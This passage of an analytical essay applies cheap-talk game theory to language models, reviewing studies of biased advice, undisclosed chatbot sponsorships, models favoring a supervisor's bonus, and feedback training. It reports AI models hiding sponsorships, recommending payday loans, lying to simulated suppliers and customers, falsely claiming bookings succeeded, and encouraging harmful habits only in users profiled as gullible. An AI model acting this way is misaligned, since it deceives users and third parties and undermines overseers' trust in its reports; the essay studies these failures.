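| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory implies, but always far more than the equilibrium allows. They typically announced the state plus their bias rather than an interval, so a state of 0.40 with a bias of 0.04 became "0.44". When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. With no bias, the models reported the state exactly.

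A reader who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. So "0.44" is honest toward that reader by the working definition, even though it is a false statement about the state. It is less honest toward a reader who doesn't know the bias.

Telling the models to maximize their payoff made a negligible difference. An attachment to honesty doesn't seem to explain this, because the prompt that stressed honesty didn't prevent exaggeration either. About a third of the messages at a bias of 0.01 were written under that prompt, so given the 99.5% figure, the models must nearly always have added the bias there too.

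People also tend to reveal more in laboratory games of this kind than the theory implies. One possible reason is that lying itself makes them worse off. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, extends Sobel and Crawford's model with a penalty for lying, which could represent the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria he studies, senders nearly always claim a higher state than the true one. Readers expect this and adjust, so the exaggeration doesn't systematically deceive them.

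Senders in Kartik's model keep exaggerating because readers would assume a truthful claim was inflated and discount it. Analysts at brokerage firms face a similar problem if clients expect them to favor companies that do business with the firm. In the model, senders with very high states have no room to exaggerate further, so they send the same messages as one another. The more senders lose by lying, the less they exaggerate and the more readers learn.

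Training a language model to be honest could act like a cost of lying. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, because each model sent its messages without seeing how the receiver responded.

#### Why vagueness did not pay

Vague messages also gave the models no advantage. The program that played the receiver inferred each model's habits from its messages. If a model always added 0.04, the program could subtract 0.04, and the model would lose $0.04^2 = 0.0016$. If the model named the four equilibrium intervals instead, it would lose 0.0148.

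In the equilibrium, a sender considers exaggerating on one occasion while the receiver goes on interpreting messages as before. In the benchmark, the receiver's interpretation instead adjusted to whatever rule the model followed, so being vague could only add error. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness were advantageous.

Another, less reassuring explanation for the reported numbers is that the model expected the reader to take them literally. In that case, the message that maximizes the sender's payoff is exactly the state plus the bias. A model that expected the reader to correct for the exaggeration would send the same "0.44", so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

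### Whether the models could have played the equilibrium

The models might have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the intervals. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium had. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four older models almost never did.

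The formula for the intervals is standard, so the reasoning models may have reproduced it from their training data. The researchers also gave the models a number that was too large by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2% of theirs. GPT-5.5 mostly produced labels that fitted the number it was given, such as "Interval 9". Gemini is therefore the only one of the eight models for which there is good evidence that it worked out the equilibrium itself.

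Still, failure to understand the game can't fully explain why the reasoning models revealed so much. In separate questions, they correctly identified both the receiver's ideal action and their own ideal action in 41 of 45 cases. Following the hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias that Hasani Balyani and colleagues compared.

These results depend on a correction the researchers made to their program for reading messages. The original program took the first number in each message and applied a single formula to it, which worked when the messages were plain numbers. After the hint, however, the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, so the program placed 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named a correct interval in 80% of its messages, but the program counted only two intervals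 in use.

The researchers changed the program to treat each kind of message separately, and checked the wording directly, without a statistical estimate. They also corrected a formula that could never count more than two intervals. Since they made the main fix after seeing the data, another team would ideally repeat the test with the corrected method fixed in advance. The basic finding about exaggeration is easier to trust, because anyone can compare the reported numbers with the states.

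### Learning from the payoff

In the benchmark, the bias was a sentence in a prompt, and a model that ignored it lost no reward. Condorelli and Furlan's two programs had no such instruction, but they learned from the payoffs their choices produced.

The sender saw one of six evenly spaced states and chose among six messages that initially meant nothing. The receiver chose among 11 actions. The programs approached full honesty only when the bias was close to zero, and the sender revealed less as the bias increased. Between about 0.1 and 0.3, the programs settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above that range, the sender revealed nothing.

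When the sender's bias was below 0.1, the learned messages were often less informative than they could have been. Neighboring states were 0.2 apart, so a sender with a bias that small does better by telling the truth than by claiming the next state up, and full honesty was stable. But once the bias reached about 0.05, the programs had moved to an equilibrium that reveals less. Giving them more time to experiment brought them closer to the best outcome.

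In most of these simulations the receiver did at least as well as if it had ignored the sender. When low states were more likely than high ones, however, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored every message, while the sender did better. So a receiver can do worse by listening even when it learns from its own payoffs. Condorelli and Furlan found this result surprising and had no convincing explanation for it.

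#### Prompted and trained incentives

At a bias of 0.12, the language models revealed more than four times as much as the most informative equilibrium, while the learning programs stayed close to the equilibria of their own game. This suggests that models mostly disregard an incentive they read about but adapt to one that determines their reward. An operator's instruction to "recommend our products" in a system prompt is the first kind of incentive, and training a model on sales is the second.

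The two setups differ in more than the type of incentive, however. The language models had already learned ordinary words from human writing, whereas the programs had to invent a code from nothing. The receiver in the benchmark also learned the sender's habits after the messages were complete, while in the simulations the sender and receiver kept adjusting to each other.

That second difference matters a good deal. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, where the receiver always knew the sender's current rule, communication did better than in the best equilibrium, even with a bias of 0.1 or 0.2. The sender used one message for the high states and a nearly separate message for each lower state.

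In a low state, the sender gradually learned to use the message that belonged to a higher state, and in that higher state it then moved on to a message from higher still. Eventually the sender used the lowest message only in random experiments, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and chose a middling action. That made the message useful to senders with states near the middle, and the cycle began again. Training on a biased reward therefore doesn't always reduce information to the equilibrium level, because a quick, well-informed receiver can keep it higher.

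Experiments with trained language models also provide some evidence. Training on satisfaction ratings brought the shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* close to a pooling equilibrium, while the models in *Moloch's Bargain* that learned from simulated customers wrote mostly accurate sales pitches. Neither experiment varied the bias in controlled steps. A cleaner test would give the same language model the same bias, once through its prompt and once through its reward, and let the same kind of reader respond. Until someone runs that test, the benchmark is evidence about what models do when a prompt describes a conflict of interest, but only weak evidence about models whose training rewarded them for exploiting one.

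### When readers do not know the bias

The state-plus-bias message misleads readers who can't subtract the bias, such as a patient who doesn't know who trained the model or a shopper who doesn't know that a recommendation is sponsored.

For a small bias, though, believing the message does little harm in this model. A patient who hears "0.44" and takes it literally misses her best dose by 0.04 and loses 0.0016. In the four-interval equilibrium, where everyone knows the bias, she would lose 0.0132 on average. Knowing about the bias makes her suspicious of precise claims, and the lost precision hurts her more than a small exaggeration would.

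Believing the message is worse than ignoring it only when the bias is about 0.3 or larger. This threshold depends heavily on using squared losses, which treat small errors as nearly harmless. If 0.42 were the highest safe dose for this patient, an extra 0.04 would matter a great deal.

A reader who guesses the bias wrongly can also end up worse off than if she hadn't corrected for it at all. If the true bias is 0.01 and a suspicious patient subtracts 0.12, her loss is 0.0121, compared with 0.0001 if she had believed the number. General advice to distrust models therefore helps only if it leads readers to discount by roughly the right amount.

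Trusting readers face a greater risk when the same message also goes to skeptical ones. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of readers take the number literally and the rest correctly subtract the usual exaggeration, $c$. The first group takes $\omega + c$ and the second takes $\omega$. The manufacturer does best when the average dose is $\omega + b$, which requires

$$c = b/\lambda.$$

If all patients are trusting, the model exaggerates by $b$. If half are, it exaggerates by $2b$, and if only a quarter are, by $4b$. With $b = 0.04$ and a quarter of patients trusting, the model adds 0.16 to the true dose. The trusting patients then lose 0.0256, 16 times as much as when everyone is trusting. The skeptics lose nothing, except near the top of the scale, where the model runs out of room to exaggerate and they can't easily tell high doses apart.

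This calculation assumes that training has found the best exaggeration and that the skeptics know what it is. But it fits earlier work on trusting receivers that Kartik describes, including models by Ying Chen and by Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani. When some receivers may take messages literally, lying can hurt the sender, because an extreme claim can push those receivers further than the sender wants. The result is inflated language, as in Kartik's own model.

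Skeptical readers may also be too slow to learn how much a sender usually exaggerates. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver adapts more slowly than the sender, the messages will carry less information, because the sender will keep responding to outdated reactions. They suggest that the messages could become increasingly extreme and communication might even collapse. They haven't tested this. The worry is realistic when a patient asks about a dose once or twice a year while the developer trains a new version every few months.

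## Operators, supervisors and users as judges of what others read

Telling language models to maximize their own payoff did not make them exaggerate more. A business that writes a system prompt usually asks for something more concrete, such as favoring a particular airline, and models do respond to that. A booking site that asks for this is a principal, like the painkiller's manufacturer. A supervisor can also be a principal, as can a user who sends an agent to deal with other people.

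### A booking site and its customers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 language models to recommend flights. The system prompt told the model that the site had sponsorship deals with some airlines and suggested giving their flights priority. The customer knew where and when she wanted to fly but not which flights existed. The model had a list of two, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

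Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

At these rates, a customer can learn very little from the recommendation. Suppose she wants the cheaper of two comparable flights and knows nothing else about them. Claude would recommend it 72% of the time. GPT-5.1 would recommend it half the time, which is no better than chance. Grok would recommend it only 17% of the time, so a customer who knew about the sponsorship could save money by booking the other flight.

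The models also treated customers differently depending on how well off they seemed, which the researchers signalled with clues such as an occupation in the customer's message. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed privileged and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged. Reasoning before answering widened the gap, raising the rate for privileged customers by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for disadvantaged ones by about 9, although the fall could be due to chance.

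A richer customer can better afford to overpay, so this pattern may reflect some concern for customers' welfare. But even when the prompt showed that a customer had only enough money for the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest helped in many cases but had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. Steering raised both models' rates of sponsored recommendations in all but one of the settings tested, often to over 90%, even when the prompt told them to put the customer first.

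### What the assistant leaves out

Much of this is compliance with the site, which asked the model to favor some airlines. A customer who could read that request would treat the recommendation as an advertisement. Whether she can recognize it as one depends on what the assistant's reply discloses, which Wu and colleagues measured in a second experiment. The customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the model also had information about a sponsored alternative. Another language model graded the replies.

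The grader found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time on average, and left out the sponsorship 65% of the time.

The table combines the two experiments for four models. The ranges cover both kinds of customer, and results with and without reasoning where the researchers tested both.

| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Described the sponsored flight more favorably | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
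|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Grok promoted the sponsored flight hardest but was also the most open about the sponsorship. Claude almost never praised the sponsored flight and almost never mentioned the deal. A hidden sponsorship does little harm if it doesn't change the advice, so Claude's silence probably misled fewer customers than one would guess from the last column. But Claude recommended the expensive flight in more than a quarter of the first experiment's trials, and a customer who heard nothing about the deal couldn't tell which of those recommendations to doubt.

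Compliance doesn't require this silence, because a model can favor an airline and still say that the airline pays for the favorable treatment. One innocent explanation is that models treat a system prompt as private, but the customer is equally uninformed either way. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding a sponsorship could also break US consumer law, since the Federal Trade Commission objects to rankings that look objective but depend on payment.

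Some models also promoted products when their instructions gave them little reason to. In one test, a user in serious financial trouble wanted advice. The prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies, while the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time. Following the instruction doesn't explain those models' replies, unless they treated an expensive loan as being in the user's interest.

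A milder version used the same condition for study services. Every model solved the student's math problem, so the student didn't need outside help. Grok still promoted a service in 47% of replies and Claude in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

### A repeat with other models

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models from the original study. The customer wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or another for $500–700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the models individually.

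The models promoted the payday lenders even more often than before. The two OpenAI models did so in 200 out of 200 replies, and the open models in 958 out of 1,000. These counts may be somewhat too high, because the program looked for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against payday loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

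#### Following the request or the money

A model that serves the site's financial interests should favor the sponsor more when the commission is larger. To test this, Wu and colleagues told the models the commission rate and the customer's wealth. They then modelled the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation as

$$\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s.$$

Here $c_s$ is the price of the sponsored flight, $c_n$ the price of the other, $w$ the customer's wealth and $r$ the commission rate. The baseline $\alpha$ is the model's tendency to favor the sponsor regardless of the stakes. The size of $\beta$ shows how much the customer's loss affects the model's choice, and $\gamma$ shows how much the site's commission affects it. Most models had a high baseline and a positive $\beta$, but $\gamma$ was often close to zero.

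The difference was clearer when Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20%, or from $13 to $260 on a $1,300 ticket, changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

So the models seem to respond to the request much more than to how much the operator gains. The two-audience conditions depend on the size of the stakes, so they apply less well to prompted models. A booking assistant, for example, may recommend the sponsor when hardly anything is at stake.

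Maier and colleagues also report that their baseline for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86, but this is weak evidence that the original findings hold up. All the baselines in the original table lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they are probabilities, while 0.81 is a log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 0.69. The two regressions also measured wealth in different ways. The similar patterns for wealth, commission and apparent income are better evidence.

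#### When the grader sees what the customer does not

Maier and colleagues' first attempt produced very different figures, because of three technical details that the original paper's description left open.

- **Too little room for the grader.** They allowed the grading model only 64 tokens. It spent them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program marked every trial "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%.
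- **Answers in the wrong field.** Some models put their reply to the customer in a field meant for reasoning. The program saved an empty reply and never graded it, so reasoning models seemed to bring up sponsored flights less often than they did.
- **Private reasoning in view.** The grader could read the models' reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the customer. Models seemed to hide the sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with about 96% in the original study.

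In the last case, the judge credited the models with honesty that appeared only in text customers would never see.

The choice of grader still mattered after the researchers fixed these errors. On the same 1,000 replies, three graders put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. They disagreed even more about disclosure. GPT-4o marked 33% of replies as hiding a sponsorship, while an open model marked only 5%. Wu and colleagues' 65% average is therefore less certain than their finding that most models recommended the expensive flight.

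### What a customer can do about it

Maier and colleagues also added a short request to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the customer | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
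| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The results in the last row barely depended on the grader. But the paper's title overstates the table's role, because the winning request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. For the open models, that rule worked almost as well without a table. Maier and colleagues didn't test a request for a table alone, so they can't show how much the table contributes.

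A table should still help, because it makes the advice easier to check. A customer who sees a $600 flight listed next to a $1,300 one doesn't have to trust a recommendation. The message is no longer pure cheap talk, although she still relies on the assistant to list every flight and copy the prices correctly.

This remedy works best when the customer already knows what she wants. "Pick the cheapest" is a sensible rule for two similar flights, but a patient who asks which painkiller is safe has no such rule to give. The site in these experiments also only suggested favoring its sponsors, whereas an operator could write a firmer instruction or tell the model to refuse comparisons.

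A customer also has to suspect that there is something to guard against. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 179 people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. One group's chatbot had no ads. The other two groups used a chatbot that included product recommendations in its answers, but only one of these groups saw them labelled as advertising.

Even with the label, 49% of people noticed no ads. Many noticed the chatbot mentioning products but didn't think of this as advertising. Without the label, people rated answers that contained ads as more credible and helpful than answers without any. With the label, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Few clicked on the label for details, and several instead asked the chatbot about its advertising, even though they had reason to doubt its answers.

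These ratings are a problem for developers who hope users' feedback will keep a model honest. If a reader gives a thumbs-up to an answer without recognizing the ad in it, the rating would reward the ad. Giving readers' reactions more weight in training helps only if readers can tell when an answer serves someone else's interests.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising in ChatGPT differs from both experiments. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads don't influence the answers and that it optimizes those answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also promises to label ads clearly. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the ads appear below the answer and are visually separate from it.

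ChatGPT shows ads only to users of its Free and Go plans. In late August 2026, less than 200 days after the ads launched, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reported that they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

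In terms of the weighted reward, answer independence is a promise that advertisers' interests have no weight in the answer. OpenAI has an incentive to break it, because advertisers can pay for each click, so an answer that made a shopper keener to buy could bring in more money. An outsider can check where an ad appears, but that doesn't show whether advertising revenue affected how OpenAI trained the model or how the model worded its answer. Researchers could put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT on plans with and without ads, but they would have to make sure both plans used the same model.

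OpenAI is also adding chats in which an AI agent represents a business. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that businesses can also publish an agent without paying for an ad. OpenAI builds each agent from the business's instructions and product list, and labels the chat separately.

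A brand's agent is in much the same position as the booking assistant, because the brand is its operator and wants the user to buy. With the separate label, the user can at least see whose agent it is and discount its claims, as the patient did with the adviser on commission. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some users will miss the label, although a separate chat may be harder to overlook than a note beside an answer.

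Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that Microsoft's Copilot puts ads below its answers, with a sentence explaining how they relate to the conversation. Google can show ads within its AI Overviews in some markets. Anthropic has pledged to keep conversations with Claude free of ads, advertisers' influence and unrequested product placements.

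#### Ads that reach the model first

Some ads reach the user only if a model passes them on. An AI agent that shops or searches for someone calls outside tools, and the tools' operators can put paid items in the results. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, surveyed tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. They found signs of advertising in only 0.57% of the 101,363 open servers they examined.

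Of the 6,499 ads that appeared in the results, only 9.3% carried an explicit label such as "sponsored". The researchers also checked for other signs, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad, and 42.2% of the ads had no label or other sign. Even a careful agent can't warn its user about a payment it has no information about. When an ad is labelled, the agent still has to tell the user, and many of Wu and colleagues' models failed to disclose a sponsorship they had information about.

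Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each ad carry its disclosure in a standard format. The user's software could then display the disclosure regardless of what the model wrote, so the user would no longer depend on the model for it.

### A supervisor with a bonus

A manager who asks an AI assistant for advice is usually the first to read the advice and the one who judges it, but bad advice harms the company. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model's advice changes when its prompt names a manager with something to gain.

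Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to keep funding its projects. One document showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was either $40,000 above that target or $30,000 below it. The company could raise this year's income by cutting a $75,000 research program or an $80,000 marketing campaign, but might lose sales later.

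Two sentences in the system prompt identified who the model reported to (the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor) and stated that the model was independent of the other two. The request for advice also named the recipient. Otherwise, the models received the same information for each decision and an instruction to judge objectively.

So and Imas measured how much of a project's budget each model recommended cutting. When the forecast fell short of the target, models that reported to the chief executive raised the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for models that reported to the board and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor. A company that is about to miss a target may have good reasons to save money, so the increase under the auditor serves as a baseline.

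That leaves 3.8 points as the effect of reporting to the chief executive, but the evidence for it is weak. If the reporting line made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time (p = 0.065). This misses the usual 5% threshold, even though So and Imas used a one-sided test, which makes the threshold easier to reach. Comparing the chief executive with the board and auditor combined gives a gap of 4.2 points (p = 0.027), but they didn't correct for making several comparisons.

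Two other results support this interpretation. The first comes from a placebo decision about buying equipment, which wouldn't affect operating income. The forecast made no detectable difference to that decision, whoever the model reported to, so the models weren't just becoming cautious because the company was near a target.

The other result comes from a follow-up in which every model reported to the chief executive and the researchers varied who would get the bonus. The recommended cut rose by 12.2 points when the supervisor would get it and by 4.2 points when another executive would. The 8-point gap has a one-sided p-value of 0.008 and was positive in all four models tested. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the supervisor's role stayed the same and only the person who benefited changed.

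In a further follow-up, the documents stated how much future value a cut would destroy, and the gap between the chief executive and the auditor grew to 7.8 points. This result is weaker than it looks because most of the gap came from extra restraint under the auditor. Models that reported to the auditor lowered their cuts by 6.9 points, while those that reported to the chief executive raised theirs by only 0.9. The researchers had also left out one model, DeepSeek R1, after seeing that its results ran the other way. With that model included, the gap is 4.2 points.

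Under the chief executive, five of the eight models raised their recommended cuts by between 9.5 and 18.8 points. The other three, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed no significant increase. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight models partly to include some that would respond and some that wouldn't, so five out of eight isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. Most of the eight were well behind the leading models by the time the paper appeared.

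#### Biased advice and hidden reasons

A recommendation to cut a research program isn't a false statement, even when it favors the chief executive. Whether it is honest toward the company depends on the reasons given. A board member can take the chief executive's bonus into account if the recommendation includes the fact that the cut would secure it, but not if it mentions only the program's risks.

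Some recommendations openly named the bonus as a reason to cut. In another trial, the model's reasoning included a calculation that a cut would secure the bonus and a note that the bonus should not be the main reason. The recommendation it sent mentioned only risks and short-term returns, so a board member who read only that summary would not learn that the bonus had been part of the reasoning. So and Imas caution that a short summary leaves out many things and that this example doesn't prove deliberate concealment.

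The researchers tried several one-sentence remedies. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and should not influence its advice cut the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9 in four models. A general request to identify conflicts reduced the effect by about a quarter, with wide uncertainty, and a reminder to consider all stakeholders made little difference. The researchers collected some of these results months apart, so changes in the models may have affected the comparison.

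The chief executive in this experiment never rated an answer or asked for a favor. If the reporting line did change the advice, describing the judge was enough to change it, without any reward. Companies that write "you report to" in a system prompt to explain who is in charge may also be changing the advice the model gives.

### People outside the conversation

When a user sends an agent to negotiate with a supplier or file a claim with an insurer, the user judges the agent's messages, but the supplier or insurer reads them. These readers can't rate the messages and seldom know what the user asked for.

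Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), studied people who could earn more by reporting a higher die roll than they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When they delegated the report to a machine and could only choose a goal for it, somewhere between accuracy and profit, they could benefit from a lie without telling one or asking for one, and fewer than one in five stayed honest.

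In related experiments, people gave written instructions to either a human agent or a language model. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents mostly refused and the models mostly complied. A specific ban on misreporting worked better than a general appeal to ethics. Similarly, among the remedies So and Imas tested, the sentence that named the bonus worked better than the general reminders.

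In the die-roll experiments, an agent told to cheat couldn't both obey its principal and be honest with whoever paid out the money, so it could be honest only by refusing. The flight assistants could have promoted the sponsor and also disclosed the deal. A model that hides a sponsorship can therefore become more honest without disobeying anyone.

A model can also deceive outsiders when its principal has asked only for a result. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives models a simulated vending-machine company and tells them to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them, and promised a customer a refund but then chose not to send it. The prompt hadn't asked the model to lie, although "whatever it takes" could easily suggest that lying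 was acceptable. The suppliers and customers were simulated, and a model may behave differently if it thinks it is playing a game.

### What developers' rules promise

The honesty norms in Anthropic's constitution for Claude cover outsiders as well as users. Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", including by creating false impressions through selective framing. Not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf is one of the constitution's standards for a good professional. Operators can restrict Claude or give it a persona, but they aren't supposed to turn it against the users it is talking to.

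OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, states that by default the assistant should not mislead the user, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The rule is about what the assistant owes the user, so it offers less explicit protection to a supplier who receives an email the assistant wrote.

GPT-5.1's silence about sponsorships is hard to defend under these rules. Most customers would read a recommendation differently if they knew the airline had paid for it. Claude 4.5 Opus was just as silent but did less to promote the sponsored flight, so it is more debatable whether it created a false impression. The lies in Andon Labs' simulation plainly conflict with Anthropic's rule.

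Recommending the sponsored flight doesn't break either honesty rule on its own. A business may promote its own products, and the customer can allow for that if she knows whose assistant she is talking to. With the payday loans, a model could disclose the sponsorship and describe the interest rate accurately but still give a desperate person harmful advice, which would be a failure of care for the user more than of honesty.

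Rules about third parties are also harder to enforce through training than rules about users. If an agent wins a discount by making a false claim of loyalty to a supplier, a grader who sees only the final price will see good negotiation. To penalize the false claim, the grader would have to read the agent's messages to the supplier and check them against what the agent knew.

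## Outputs that change with the audience

The adviser was honest with the patient because the hospital read the same report she did. If he could write a separate report for each reader, he would tell the hospital the truth and tell the patient that every tablet was safe. She would work this out and go back to ignoring him.

The people who judge a language model's outputs and the people who read them rarely see the same text, but they use the same model. Its outputs are therefore public if it would give the same answer to the same question whoever was reading. This is the fourth of the six premises, and it fails if the conversation contains clues about the reader and training makes the answers depend on those clues. The model can then follow a different policy for each reader, which amounts to talking to each in private.

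### What separate answers change

A sender who writes separate messages no longer has to weigh one receiver against the other. By Farrell and Gibbons's Proposition 1, if the sender can't be honest with both receivers in a shared message, separate messages won't make that possible. But they can end honesty that a shared message sustained. Under one-sided discipline, the sender stops being honest with the reader who depended on the judge's presence, while under mutual discipline the sender stops being honest with both receivers.

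Separate messages help under subversion. When a correct decision by the hospital was worth only 0.5 to the adviser, he lied in the shared report. A confidential report to the hospital would be honest, and the patient would lose nothing, because she learned nothing from the shared report. Confidential letters of recommendation work for the same reason. If a model drafts references and candidates can give them a thumbs-down, a letter only the employer sees could be franker than one the candidate also sees.

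When a model gives judges and readers separate answers and readers' reactions don't affect training, the reward depends only on what judges see, so it neither encourages nor penalizes lying to readers. The model may still be honest with readers out of habit, but the judges' interests no longer ensure it.

A model doesn't need to recognize its audience perfectly for discipline to break down. Suppose judges and readers each account for half of the conversations that affect the reward. As in the Princeton game of one-sided discipline, the truth earns 25 more than a lie from a judge and 15 less from a reader. A clue in the conversation identifies the audience correctly with probability $q$. When the clue points to a reader, the truth earns on average

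$$25(1-q) - 15q = 25 - 40q$$

more than a lie. This stays positive until $q$ reaches 62.5%, so discipline survives a weak clue but not a moderately good one.

### Vulnerable users in a crowd

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained on the approval of simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad advice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In most settings, another copy of that model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations stood in for thumbs-up clicks and the worst-rated sixteenth for thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

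When every user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

A setting with two kinds of user is closer to the two-audience model. In it, users brought problems such as gambling or smoking to a chatbot therapist. Most users rewarded sound advice, but "gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. A profile in the prompt described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

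If the model had used a single policy for everyone, the other 98% of users would have protected this minority. Suppose encouragement gets a reward of 1 with a gameable user and -1 with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would average $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$ per conversation, so training would remove the behavior. A model that can identify the gameable users can encourage only them and avoid the penalty with everyone else.

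With these payoffs, encouragement is worthwhile only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable, so a smaller gameable minority requires a stronger clue. If 2% of users are gameable, the clue must be at least 49 times as common among them as among other users. A profile that describes the user as gullible easily meets this standard.

Williams and colleagues also tested subtler clues, using equal numbers of gameable and other users. When they removed the profiles and made the messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled to distinguish users in one-turn conversations but managed it in two turns. When the opening messages were identical, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. Even a weak clue is enough when the two groups are the same size, so these tests don't show that a model could use subtle clues to find gameable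 users when they make up only 2% of all users.

In another version, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to exploit the red group faster than it had learned to exploit those whose profiles called them gullible, possibly because the word "gullible" made it more careful at first.

Paid raters are harder to target individually because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues note that raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception. A model could also treat raters, as a group, differently from users if rating tasks look different from ordinary conversations.

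#### Remedies that failed

The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapist's harmful behavior hardly fell. But its scores on safety benchmarks improved, which made it look safer than it was.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. This setting favored the filter, because it could see the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

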